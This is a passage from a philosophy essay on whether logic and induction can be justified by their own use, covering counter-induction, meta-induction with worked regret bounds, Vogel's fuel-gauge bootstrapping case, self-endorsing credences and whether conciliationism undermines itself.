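| The same package, with consequences drawn by classical logic | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |

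Priest's package contains a contradiction. By classical rules, everything follows from a contradiction, including that 1 = 0, so the package scores zero for avoiding absurdity. By its own rules, the package loses a point for the contradiction, but not everything follows from it. The same package therefore wins or loses depending on which rules we use to draw its consequences, even with the same criteria and weights. People may also disagree about the weights, as they may about any list of theoretical virtues.

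Priest's package wins on these numbers if each package is judged by its own logic, which sounds fair, but a classical logician will object that this lets Priest's package set the standard by which it is judged. A referee who uses only the rules that both sides accept, which sounds fairer still, is using the Logic of Paradox, because every inference that is valid in that logic is also valid in classical logic, but not the other way round. That referee will never derive "1 = 0" from the contradiction.

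Nava points out that the adoption problem, if it worked, would also bear on this dispute. His six basic rules include the rule for inferring that a sentence is true from the sentence itself and the rule for inferring the reverse. Given very minimal assumptions, these two rules are inconsistent with classical logic. If nobody could give up a basic rule, we would have to give up classical logic. Nava thinks that people can give up basic rules, so he leaves open whether to give up classical logic or the rules for truth.

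Boghossian and Wright have a more general objection to judging a logic by its success in science. People also use logic to reason about what would happen if the laws of physics were different, and it's unclear why a rule's usefulness in describing the actual world should give anyone confidence in it in those cases. Williamson and Priest could answer that they also count success in mathematics and in reasoning about truth and meaning. Their method does eliminate tonk and modus morons, because these rules let one derive anything at all and so score nothing for avoiding absurdity, whichever of the two logics one uses to draw the consequences. But it hasn't produced agreement on which of the two logics to accept, since Williamson arrives at classical logic by applying it and Priest doesn't.

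## Using past success to defend learning from the past

Neither classical logic nor the Logic of Paradox can tell Anna whether Peter will be late today. His record this week is consistent with his being late again and with his being on time, so she has to reason inductively. David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can justify doing so. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. When we infer that the next loaf of bread will nourish us because bread always has, we assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this, because nature could change course without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either. Unobserved cases have resembled observed ones before, but to conclude that they will again, we must assume the very thing in question. Hume thought that habit, not reason, leads people to make such inferences.

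If asked to defend induction, most people would still point to its past success. In *The Problem of Induction*, Wesley Salmon compares them to a crystal gazer who uses his crystal ball to predict that crystal gazing will work. If we object that it hasn't worked so far, he replies that the ball also predicts science will soon do very badly, and asks why we may use our method to judge itself when he may not do the same with his.

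### Two rules with the same defence

Max Black thought that induction could support itself without a vicious circle. His rule leads from "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B" to "the next A will probably be B". He applied the rule to its own uses, arguing that most uses with true premises have led to true conclusions, so the next one probably will too. This argument is rule-circular but not premise-circular, since no premise mentions any future use of the rule.

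Salmon replies with a counter-inductive rule, which leads from "most As examined have been non-B" to "the next A will probably be B". Someone who follows it and has met mostly dark-eyed Italians expects the next one to have light eyes. Suppose that people have tried both rules on the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Whenever one rule gives the right answer the other gives the wrong one, so if induction succeeded 90 times, counter-induction succeeded 10 times. People who now apply each rule to these records reach the following conclusions:

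| | The next use of induction | The next use of counter-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive reasoner | will succeed, because 90 of 100 uses succeeded | will fail, because 90 of 100 uses failed |
| Counter-inductive reasoner | will fail, because 90 of 100 uses succeeded | will succeed, because 90 of 100 uses failed |

Each reasoner ends up trusting their own rule and distrusting the other, and the counter-inductive reasoner trusts their rule more each time it fails. David Lewis called methods that recommend themselves in this way "immodest".

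Either rule could have failed Black's test, so the test isn't trivial. If induction had succeeded only 10 times and counter-induction 90 times, the inductive reasoner would expect induction to fail next time. The counter-inductive reasoner would also expect counter-induction to fail, because it had mostly succeeded. But on any given record, either both rules pass or both fail, so we can't use the test to choose between them.

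Black would reject a self-supporting argument for any rule that we have independent reasons to reject. One such reason against counter-induction requires only arithmetic. Suppose that a third of the balls drawn from an urn were red, a third green and a third blue. Most were not red, so by counter-induction the next ball will probably be red. By the same reasoning, it will probably be green and probably be blue. If the rule makes each conclusion as probable as the share of past cases that went against it, each colour gets a probability of 2/3, and the three add up to 2. But a counter-inductive reasoner can avoid this objection by using the rule only for questions with two possible answers.

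The other obvious reason to reject counter-induction is that it has mostly been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* relies on this in defending what it calls the Fair-Treatment Principle, which treats a way of reasoning as innocent until proven guilty. On this view, we may use induction even to defend induction, because we have no specific reason to doubt it, but counter-induction's record is a reason to reject it. But a counter-inductive reasoner doesn't accept that a bad record counts against a rule, so the principle settles the matter only among people who already learn from experience.

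Black accepted much of this. He denied that induction needs a general justification, and he did not offer his argument as an answer to Hume. He claimed that inductive support comes in degrees, so people who already trust a rule somewhat can use it to find out how much trust it deserves. Someone who thought that induction succeeds about 70 times in 100 could raise her estimate after seeing 90 successes in 100, or lower it after seeing 55. Salmon doubts that Black has shown where this trust may start, but he doesn't deny that the procedure could be useful once people have a starting point.

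### If induction happens to be reliable

James Van Cleve defended the circular argument in 1984 on externalist grounds. As Henderson explains his view, if induction is in fact reliable, someone who knows that it succeeded 90 times in 100 can become justified in believing that it is reliable. The counter-inductive reasoner can't become justified this way, even though her argument has the same form, because her rule is unreliable.

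Van Cleve's reply breaks the tie between the rules by appealing to a fact that neither reasoner can check without using one of them. People who doubt that induction is reliable will also doubt that his condition holds, so the argument gives them no reason to trust induction. David Papineau, who also defends arguments of this kind, agrees that they cannot persuade a sceptic or a counter-inductive reasoner, and says that his argument is "not supposed to do very much". It lets people who already trust induction check that their beliefs are consistent. They could have found that the rule they trusted implied its own unreliability. The check is therefore useful, but the counter-inductive reasoner's beliefs also pass it.

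### Examining induction with one's whole mind

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, defends examining every principle, including induction, rather than stopping the regress with an assumption that nobody may question. To decide whether to trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, he considers how well it has worked and whether the universe seems to be one in which it would work. He asks similar questions about his own brain, and he answers them using the brain and principles he already has, since he has no others. The probability theorist E. T. Jaynes held that one should always use all the information one has, and Yudkowsky infers that people who set aside their best methods would only examine induction less well.

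His explanations do eventually form a loop. He expects the future to resemble the past because that expectation has usually served him well. The assumption that the universe is simple explains this success, and evolution explains how there came to be brains that can notice such things. But he denies that this is like believing a sheet of paper on which somebody has written "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". If that worked, people could learn about the universe without observing it. Nothing explains how the sheet would come to match the facts, whereas natural selection would have eliminated animals whose expectations were usually the opposite of what happened.

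He also insists that the examination must be able to change the principles. If nature stopped being regular, he would have to start questioning induction. *My Kind of Reflection* explains that he developed this view by thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code. It also describes how people have already improved their standard of simplicity by using it. To untrained people, Thor sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. As scientists learned more about how the universe works, they concluded that the equations are simpler in a mathematical sense, and people have revised their idea of simplicity to match.

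Yudkowsky does not treat consistency as evidence of truth. If someone invents a map of a city and makes four copies, all five maps agree and all are wrong. He also thinks people can use induction to predict whether induction will work next time, but not to explain why it works. He admits he hasn't worked out exactly how his loop differs from an ordinary circular argument.

A counter-inductive mind, which expects an event less the more often it has happened, could say everything that Yudkowsky says in his own defence. He raises this problem himself, imagining that he asks such minds why they keep reasoning in a way that never works and is told, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Their reasoning can even be consistent. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If she started out thinking that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, the probability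 that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she was sure that the urn held ten balls of each colour and that nobody puts balls back, it is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven balls are red. Both answers follow the laws of probability, so a mind could consistently think of everything in nature as an urn of the second kind.

The argument from evolution doesn't help against them. They could accept that natural selection has so far removed creatures like them, and conclude that it is about to favour them. They too could examine each of their principles with all the intelligence they had.

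Yudkowsky answers that no argument could persuade every possible mind, any more than it could persuade a rock, and that he wants to find the truth rather than win over ideal doubters. That seems right, but it means his policy is safe only for people who already reason fairly well. His examples suggest that many people do, even when they hold badly mistaken beliefs. He notes that believers who lose their faith still have it when they notice that nobody answers their prayers, or that the creation story doesn't make sense even on their own religious premises. They use a part of their thinking that works to correct another part. A mind that was counter-inductive about everything would have no working part to use when thinking about the future.

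### Copying whoever has done best

In 1949, Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction without claiming that it will succeed. He argued that induction is the best means available for making successful predictions. But Gerhard Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, points out that no rule for predicting events can match or beat every other rule in every possible world. For any rule, there could be a world where each day's weather is the opposite of what the rule predicts and somebody else happens to guess right every day.

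Schurz's remedy is to let the forecaster copy that person. His method, meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction rather than to events. The forecaster records how well each available method has predicted and relies more on those that have done better. In *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024), the abstract of a talk at UC Irvine, Schurz concedes to Hume that nobody can give a non-circular argument that induction is reliable. He claims only that meta-induction is optimal, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as any method the forecaster can consult. If events are hard to predict, all these methods may do badly, including meta-induction.

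The mathematics comes from the study of "prediction with expert advice" in machine learning. In each round, *m* methods each give a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of rain. The forecaster sees these numbers and then announces their own. Then it rains (1) or it doesn't (0), and each prediction's loss is its distance from the outcome, so a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 if it rains. The forecaster's regret towards a method is the forecaster's total loss minus that method's total loss. If the forecaster's total loss after 1,000 rounds is 130 and the method's is 100, the regret is 30, or 0.03 per round.

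The obvious strategy of imitating whichever method has the best record can fail badly. Suppose a forecaster chooses between two methods, A and B, and copies A when their records are tied. In the first round A is wrong and B is right, so the forecaster switches to B. In the second round B is wrong and A is right, so the records are tied again and the forecaster returns to A. If this pattern continues, the forecaster is always wrong, even though each method is right half the time.

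Schurz therefore has the forecaster take a weighted average. In the simplest version, the weight of a method is the forecaster's regret towards it, or zero if the regret is negative. Schurz calls this weight the method's attractivity. If the methods have weights *w*₁, …, *wₘ* and predict *p*₁, …, *pₘ*, the forecaster predicts

(*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *wₘpₘ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₘ*)

and takes the plain average if all the weights are zero. After *n* rounds, the forecaster's regret per round towards the best method is at most

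√(*m*/*n*)

For a version in which the weights depend exponentially on success, Schurz's book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) gives the bound

1.78 · √(ln *m* / *n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 10 methods, this comes to:

| Rounds | Simple weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0085 |

So if the best of the 10 methods has an average loss of 0.2, a forecaster using exponential weights has an average loss of at most 0.285 after 1,000 rounds and 0.2085 after 100,000. Exponential weights matter more when there are many methods. With 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds, the simple bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1, but the exponential bound is about 0.15.

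### Why the bound holds

The full proof for simple weights is short. Let *rᵢ* be the change in regret towards method *i* in one round.

1. The loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the separate losses. With the forecaster's weights, this means that *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *wₘrₘ* is at most zero.
2. Let *S* be the sum of the squares of the weights. After the round, the square of each weight is at most (*wᵢ* + *rᵢ*)², so *S* has grown by at most 2(*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *wₘrₘ*) + *r*₁² + … + *rₘ*². The part in brackets is at most zero, and each *rᵢ* lies between −1 and 1, so *S* has grown by at most *m*.
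3. After *n* rounds, *S* is therefore at most *mn*. No single regret can be greater than the square root of *S*, so none is greater than √(*mn*). Dividing by *n* gives √(*m*/*n*).

None of these steps depends on how the weather comes about. The bound holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's strategy chooses the weather to make the forecaster do badly. It also holds for any number of rounds, including future rounds, as long as the forecaster keeps using the strategy.

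A counter-inductive version of the argument would fail. Suppose induction keeps succeeding 90 times in 100 and counter-induction 10 times. A forecaster who copies whichever method has the *worst* record will copy counter-induction and lose about 0.8 more per round than induction does, however long they continue. Black's argument supported both rules equally, but this proof supports only favoring methods with good records.

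Schurz needs a second step to get from meta-induction back to ordinary induction. In the example of the two rules, induction scored 90 out of 100 and counter-induction scored 10. By the bound, the forecaster has lost at most 10 + √200, or about 24 points, while counter-induction has lost 90. The forecaster's regret towards counter-induction is therefore negative, so the forecaster gives counter-induction no weight and follows induction. This step relies on experience, but Schurz denies that it is circular, because the justification for using the record this way is mathematical.

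Ben, who rejects inductive arguments but accepts deductive ones, could accept the proof. If he wants to predict when Peter will arrive about as well as anybody he can consult, the proof gives him a reason to adopt the strategy. But it doesn't give him a reason to *believe* that Peter will be late. He could announce the same prediction as Anna every morning and still think her argument was bad.

The proof also makes several assumptions. Anyone who accepts it must already trust deduction, because it is a mathematical proof. The forecaster must remember the scores correctly and see the other methods' predictions in time to use them, so the bound doesn't cover a rival who keeps her predictions secret. Step 1 requires that the forecaster be allowed to announce an average. If the forecaster had to say "rain" or "no rain", an opponent who controlled the weather could make every answer wrong, even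 though one of the two rules "always say rain" and "always say no rain" must be right at least half the time. Choosing at random with suitable probabilities solves this problem, but only if the weather can't depend on the outcome of the random choice. The number of methods must also be finite, and small compared with the number of rounds.

### No free lunch

The bound seems to conflict with the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute. In the version that Schurz discusses in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022), all possible worlds are equally probable, and every computable prediction method, even guessing, therefore has the same expected success.

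If each of three days may be wet or dry, there are eight possible sequences. Two of them begin with two wet days, and the third day is wet in one and dry in the other. After two wet days, a method that predicts rain and a method that predicts a dry day are therefore each right in one of these sequences and wrong in the other. The same applies to every other pair of opening days. However long the sequences are, any method is right about half the time on average across all possible sequences.

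The two results are compatible because the theorem is about an average over all worlds, while the bound applies to each world separately. In worlds where some method predicts well, the weighted forecaster eventually does nearly as well. Losses in worlds where following the record misleads the forecaster cancel these gains in the average.

One can also question an average that treats every sequence of wet and dry days as equally probable. Under that assumption, each day's weather is like the toss of a fair coin, so even after 90 wet days out of 100 the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/2. The assumption therefore rules out learning from experience from the start. If instead every *proportion* of wet days is equally probable, the probability of rain tomorrow after the same 100 days is 91/102, or about 0.89.

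Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that his theorems don't only concern the case in which all worlds are equally probable. He says that for any two methods there are, loosely speaking, as many priors (assignments of starting probabilities) on which the first does better as priors on which the second does. He doesn't reject the mathematics of meta-induction. In his view, the theorems compare methods in isolation, and meta-induction is one of many "free lunches" that depend on how the errors of different methods are correlated.

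He also attributes to Schurz the prior on which all proportions are equally probable, and objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. If each of 100 gas molecules is in either the left or the right half of a box, that prior gives a probability of 1/101 to all of them being in the left half, and the same probability to exactly 50 being there. Real gases spread out, as we would expect if every arrangement of the molecules were equally probable.

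Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that he never tied meta-induction to any prior. In *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023), he maintains that Wolpert's theorem implicitly depends on a uniform prior. He may have in mind that we can say there are "as many" priors of one kind as of another only after deciding how to count them. He is right that the bound doesn't depend on a prior, since it holds in every world. But Wolpert can accept that and still deny that it gives anyone a reason to expect good predictions. Wolpert's evidence from physics can't settle which prior to start with either, at least for people who haven't decided whether to learn from experiments.

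### Which methods to score

Tom Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* treats Schurz's proposal as a refinement of Reichenbach's and raises a different difficulty. Induction may have the best record today, but another method may have the best record next month. The records therefore justify, at most, relying on induction for now and the near future, which is not enough to justify a generalisation such as "all ravens are black". Schurz's *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) develops a meta-inductive method intended to justify generalisations as well. His 2025 talk, *Meta-Induction and Its Applications in Social Epistemology*, again claims that meta-induction is optimal and extends the approach to advice from other people.

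Neither step of Schurz's argument determines which methods the forecaster should score. Nelson Goodman's example of the word "grue" shows why this matters. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. If people have examined 1,000 emeralds and all were green, then all were also grue. One method predicts that the next emerald will be green, and another predicts that it will be grue, which after midnight means blue. Both methods have perfect records, so the forecaster gives them equal weight and, just after midnight, assigns a probability of 1/2 that the next emerald will be green. The forecaster will soon recover, as the bound guarantees. But anyone who thinks the probability should have been close to 1 must have a reason beyond the record for preferring "green".

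*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a general argument of this sort about quantitative work. Before drawing any inference, people have to choose a frame, which includes deciding what to check and what will count as adequate. Any procedure for choosing frames is itself a frame, so they face the same problem in choosing the procedure. This argument seems to apply to the choice of methods and of a measure of loss. It doesn't affect the bound itself, because once someone has made those choices, the proof shows that one way of using the records has a guarantee that its counter-inductive opposite lacks.

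The forecaster also can't avoid choosing among methods by scoring every possible one. There are infinitely many, since there is a grue-like rule for every future midnight. Even for just 1,000 days of weather, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of wet and dry days, and a method that predicts each one. One of these methods will be right every day, but with this many the exponential bound comes to about 1.48, which is worse than any forecaster could do. (Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, handles infinitely many strategies by admitting them gradually.) To get a useful guarantee within 1,000 days, the forecaster has to leave out nearly all of the possible methods before there are any scores to go by.

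## Sources and rules that vouch for themselves

Schurz's forecaster can keep score because whether it rains doesn't depend on what the methods predicted. Roxanne, a driver in an example the philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000, scores her fuel gauge without any such independent outcome. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* (Melchior 2024) sets out her reasoning. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, without ever looking in the tank. From the reading and this belief, she infers that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this on many days, never finds an error, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

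Epistemologists usually call this bootstrapping, but people also use that word for starting with unproved standards and improving them, which may be sensible. Roxanne's procedure is a self-check. She tests the gauge only against its own readings, so it can't fail the test.

### Why each step looks allowed

Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but it's hard to say where she went wrong. She combined two beliefs, drew an obvious consequence and generalised from many cases, all of which people do every day. Her only other step, from the reading to the level in the tank, seems permissible if a source can give people knowledge or justified beliefs before they have any reason to think the source reliable. Vogel used the case to argue against reliabilism, which allows sources to do this. If the gauge is reliable, each of Roxanne's beliefs comes from a reliable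 process, so reliabilists seem forced to say that she ends up justified in believing the gauge is reliable.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gives a good reason not to deny that a source can justify beliefs in this way. He considers the track-record argument for perception, whose premises we can check only by looking again. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I have to look for myself to find out whether you are right. A camera doesn't help, because somebody must look at the photograph. Pointing out that our senses let us predict events doesn't help either, because we also use our senses to check the predictions.

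Alston holds that a belief is justified if it rests on how things appear to the senses and the person has no overriding reason against it. I rely on perception in practice when I look out of the window and believe that there's a goldfinch, but this principle doesn't require me to have a justified belief that perception is reliable. So the premises can be justified first and then justify the conclusion. This is Alston's answer to the obvious objection that I must already be justified in believing that perception is reliable, which would mean the argument comes too late to justify its conclusion.

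He supports this with a regress. Suppose seeing a tree justified me in believing it is there only if I also had a justified belief that seeing is reliable. Then we could ask why seeing the tree and having that belief should be enough, without another justified belief that the combination is reliable. At some point we have to accept that meeting a condition is enough, without a justified belief about the condition, and he asks, "if at some point, why not at the outset?"

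Alston claims only that circularity doesn't prevent the track-record argument from justifying its conclusion. He doesn't claim to have proved that perception is reliable, and he agrees that the argument can't convince anyone who truly doubts that it is. The argument could help people who, like Descartes in the *Meditations*, trust their senses in practice while wondering whether they have any reason to.

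Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that such principles make some knowledge look too easy even without induction. Suppose a wall looks red to me, and I conclude that it is red. It follows that the wall isn't a white one under red light. But a white wall under red light would have looked the same, so it's odd if I can rule that out just by looking and making a simple deduction.

Sosna (2021) points out in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* that if self-checks were legitimate, people could establish that any source is reliable just by using it. Salmon's crystal gazer could then use the ball to establish that the ball is reliable. Alston could reply that beliefs from a crystal ball aren't justified to begin with, since he thinks that only reliable ways of forming beliefs can justify them. But people who trust the ball will think that it is reliable.

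Alston's principle doesn't mention a difference between the goldfinch and the gauge. When I look out of the window after you, I may see a sparrow instead of a goldfinch. Roxanne counts a single reading twice, once as the gauge's answer and once as the truth, so her comparison can't reveal an error.

### Where Roxanne goes wrong

Melchior explains why Roxanne's argument wouldn't persuade a passenger who doubts the gauge. People who doubt a source should suspend judgment about information they know comes from it, unless they have other evidence. The passenger therefore won't accept the argument's premise that the tank is full.

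Roxanne might do better by being vague about how she knows the tank is full. If she says "The gauge reads 'full'. The tank is full. So the gauge is right", the passenger may suppose that she measured the fuel in some other way, and he can be persuaded without breaking any rule of rationality. But if she says "The gauge reads 'full', *therefore* the tank is full", he can see that she got the second claim from the gauge.

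Melchior also considers people who have never thought about whether a source is reliable, such as a child who believes her eyes without having the concept of a reliable source. She isn't irrational, but if she can understand an argument about whether sight is reliable, it will make her think about the question. If she then thinks that sight is reliable, she didn't need the argument, and if she starts to doubt it, she should also doubt the premises. Melchior thinks this explains why some disputes never end, such as one about the age of the Earth between a scientist and a creationist who thinks the Bible overrides all other evidence. When they argue about which sources to trust, they have no neutral source to appeal to.

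Roxanne herself trusted the gauge all along, so she has no doubts for the argument to overcome. Even so, the argument shouldn't make her any more confident in the gauge.

One might say that she should never have trusted the gauge. If I suspect that a stranger is a liar, it's no use asking him whether he is honest or how to get to the station. On this view, using a doubtful source to assess itself is no worse than using it for anything else, since we shouldn't rely on it at all. This works well for gauges and strangers, but it's harder to apply to perception or memory. If we need a reason to trust them before we may use them, Alston's regress begins again.

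Jonathan Weisberg's 2010 diagnosis lets Roxanne rely on the gauge for the fuel level, but he proposed a rule against feedback. Roughly, the intermediate conclusions people draw from their evidence can't make a further claim more probable than the evidence alone makes it. Roxanne's evidence is that the gauge gave certain readings. If these readings don't by themselves make it more probable that the gauge works, she can't make it more probable by first inferring how much fuel there was.

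A numerical example shows why this is right. Suppose Roxanne thinks the gauge is as likely to be broken as to work. A working gauge is always right, and a broken one is right half the time, at random. Each time she looks, the tank is equally likely to be full or not. When the gauge reads "full", the probability that the tank is full rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so she has learned something about the fuel. But she has learned nothing about the gauge, because the probability that it would be right was already 0.75 before she looked (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5).

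If she now treats "probably full" as simply "full", and does so on ten occasions, she will credit the gauge with ten correct readings out of ten. The probability that all ten were correct is really

0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5005

and it was the same before she took any of them. Her perfect record comes entirely from rounding up.

### Checking the gauge with a dipstick

We can calculate how much any test should change her mind. The odds that the gauge works are the probability that it works divided by the probability that it doesn't. After a test, by Bayes' theorem,

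new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the gauge works) / (probability of the result if it doesn't)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In Roxanne's self-check, the gauge is certain to agree with itself whether or not it works, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds stay the same however often she repeats the test. Michael Titelbaum calls such procedures "no-lose investigations".

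Now suppose that she buys a dipstick. It agrees with the gauge 95% of the time if the gauge works, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for an agreement is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. For a disagreement it is 0.05/0.80, or about 0.06. If she starts with a probability of 0.5, the possible results are:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the gauge works |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of self-checks | 1 | 0.50 |
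| Dipstick agrees once | 4.75 | 0.83 |
| Dipstick agrees three times | 107 | 0.99 |
| Dipstick disagrees once | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The three agreements are evidence that the gauge works because the dipstick could have given a different reading. They must also be independent, meaning that if the gauge is broken, one lucky agreement doesn't make another more likely. Dipping the stick three times while the car is parked doesn't count as three tests.

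Even without a dipstick, Roxanne could notice something wrong if the gauge still read "full" after 300 miles. But then she would be relying on her knowledge that cars use fuel, which didn't come from the gauge.

### What checks the dipstick

The table is for a case in which Roxanne knows how often a dipstick like hers agrees with working and broken gauges. Suppose instead that she gives a probability of 0.8 to her dipstick being as described, and 0.2 to its being useless and agreeing with the gauge 20% of the time whether or not the gauge works. One agreement then raises the probability that the gauge works from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that the dipstick is good from 0.8 to 0.92. Two doubtful instruments can support each other because they would be unlikely to agree if either were bad.

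Agreement between the dipstick and the gauge is much weaker evidence if the dipstick might share the gauge's mistakes. Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that whoever made the dipstick marked it by copying the gauge, so that the two always agree. Then one agreement raises the probability that the gauge works only to 0.73, and three raise it to 0.81, which is the highest it gets. After ten agreements in a row it has fallen to 0.77, because an independent dipstick would quite likely have disagreed at least once by then, so perfect agreement suggests that the dipstick was copied from the gauge.

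Roxanne can find out whether this has happened by pouring a measured ten litres into an empty tank. She then depends on the measuring jug, and if she checks the jug, she depends on her eyes, which brings her back to Alston's track-record argument.

Alston asks what would happen if people insisted on showing that they were justified in believing every premise they used. To show that I'm justified in trusting my sight, I might cite the goldfinch and many similar cases. To show that my belief about the goldfinch is justified, I'd appeal to the principle that beliefs based on how things look are justified. On Alston's view of justification, that principle is true only if such beliefs are generally true, so to defend it I must show that I'm justified in thinking that sight is reliable. But that is what I set out to show, so the argument, which was epistemically circular at the start, is now premise-circular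 and fails.

Alston concludes that no belief can ever have this complete kind of justification. He thinks this counts against philosophers who say we should examine every assumption, but he denies that it helps the sceptic, because a belief can be justified even if nobody has shown that it is. We can support any particular belief as firmly as we like, he says, but we can't also support whatever we used to support it, and whatever we used to support that, and so on.

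This is some comfort to Roxanne. She can't check everything at once, but the dipstick is still a better test than the gauge, because its reading can differ from the gauge's.

### Magazines that rate magazines

Rules for forming beliefs can also be used to assess such rules. Some are immodest in David Lewis's sense, which means that each "estimates that it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals" (quoted in Christensen 2026, *Thoroughly Modest Believing*). Lewis thought it would be unreasonable to adopt a rule that is not immodest.

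Adam Elga explains why in an example that Littlejohn quotes. The magazine *Consumer Reports* tells readers to buy only toaster X, and another magazine, *Smart Shopper*, tells them to buy only toaster Y. Suppose *Consumer Reports* also calls itself worthless and recommends following *Smart Shopper* instead. Readers can't follow all of this advice, because they would have to buy only X and also only Y.

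A magazine that rates magazines should rank itself first, but that ranking is very little evidence that its toaster ratings are reliable. Editors who rated toasters by throwing darts could also rank their own magazine first. Similarly, a counter-inductive reasoner expects counter-induction to do best.

Self-endorsement is even easier to achieve with degrees of belief, which are called credences. Suppose Carla's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7 and David's is 0.4. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, squares the distance between a credence and the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Carla's loss is therefore (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

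Carla thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, so she expects her own loss to be

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

and she expects David's to be

0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30

David makes the same calculation with a 40% chance of rain:

| | Expected loss of credence 0.7 | Expected loss of credence 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| According to Carla | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| According to David | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Each expects their own credence to do better. This is no accident. A person with credence *q* expects a credence of *x* to have a loss of

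*q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*x* − *q*)²

and this is smallest when *x* = *q*. Whatever Carla's credence had been, she would have expected it to do better than any other. It also doesn't matter that her 0.21 is less than David's 0.24, since somebody who was certain of rain would expect to lose nothing at all.

We can use the actual weather to decide between them. If it rains on 60 of 100 similar days, Carla does better, because always saying 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.25, while always saying 0.4 gives 0.28. If it rains on only 40 of the days, David does better.

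Self-endorsement also depends on how we measure accuracy. Christensen considers a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The sensible credence in heads is 0.6. But if we measure inaccuracy by unsquared distance from the truth, someone with that credence expects to be off by 0.48 and expects a person who is certain of heads to be off by only 0.40. The sensible credence therefore doesn't endorse itself on this measure, which is why advocates of immodesty prefer measures like the Brier score. There are other arguments for the Brier score, but if people choose it because it makes sensible credences endorse themselves, that self-endorsement gives little support to those credences.

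### A rule that tells you to doubt it

Some rules seem impossible to justify by their own standards. One is conciliationism, the view that you should move towards the opinion of your peers, meaning equally able people, when they disagree with you. If you and a colleague are equally good at arithmetic and get different answers, it would be strange to assume that the colleague made the mistake. Christensen thinks the same about philosophy. He cites David Bourget's finding that two randomly chosen philosophers are likely to disagree on about half of the 100 questions in a 2020 survey. A philosopher who is confident of being right about most of those questions must think they are either very lucky or exceptionally talented.

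The reasoning behind conciliationism also applies beyond disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes Aisha, a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen, which impairs people's reasoning without their noticing, and that pilots in this condition get such calculations right only half the time. She shouldn't conclude that the thin air hasn't affected her on the grounds that she has enough fuel and calculated that she does. She would be repeating Roxanne's mistake by using her own reasoning to check itself, as Roxanne did with her gauge.

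Many able philosophers reject conciliationism. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) describes Connie, who has a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism, and Steadman, who is equally confident that people should stick to their own view of the evidence. They respect each other, and neither persuades the other in a long discussion. Connie then applies conciliationism to this disagreement and lowers her credence in it to about 0.5.

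But now she is no longer sure that she should have. If Steadman's rule is right, she should have stayed at 0.99. She might take an average of what the two rules recommend, weighted by her credence in each, which gives about 0.75. But then she is more confident in conciliationism again, so she should give more weight to its recommendation, which brings her down to about 0.62, and so on. Matt Weiner pointed out that this process can settle down. If she started out certain of her rule, her final credence *c* satisfies

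*c* = *c* × 0.5 + (1 − *c*) × 1

so *c* = 2/3. Christensen finds this number stable but peculiar. The more Connie believes in conciliationism, the more this calculation lowers her credence in it, and the more she believes in Steadman's rule, the more it raises it.

Elga argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010) that the problem is deeper because conciliationism gives incoherent advice. Christensen illustrates the argument with someone whose credence in internalism about justification would be 0.9 if she considered only the arguments. Because her peers disagree, conciliationism requires her to lower it to 0.52. Her peers also disagree about conciliationism, so she must become less confident of that too. But if she is less confident that she should listen to her peers, it seems she should raise her credence in internalism above 0.52, so applying conciliationism to itself would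 lead her to violate what it requires about internalism.

### May the rule make an exception for itself?

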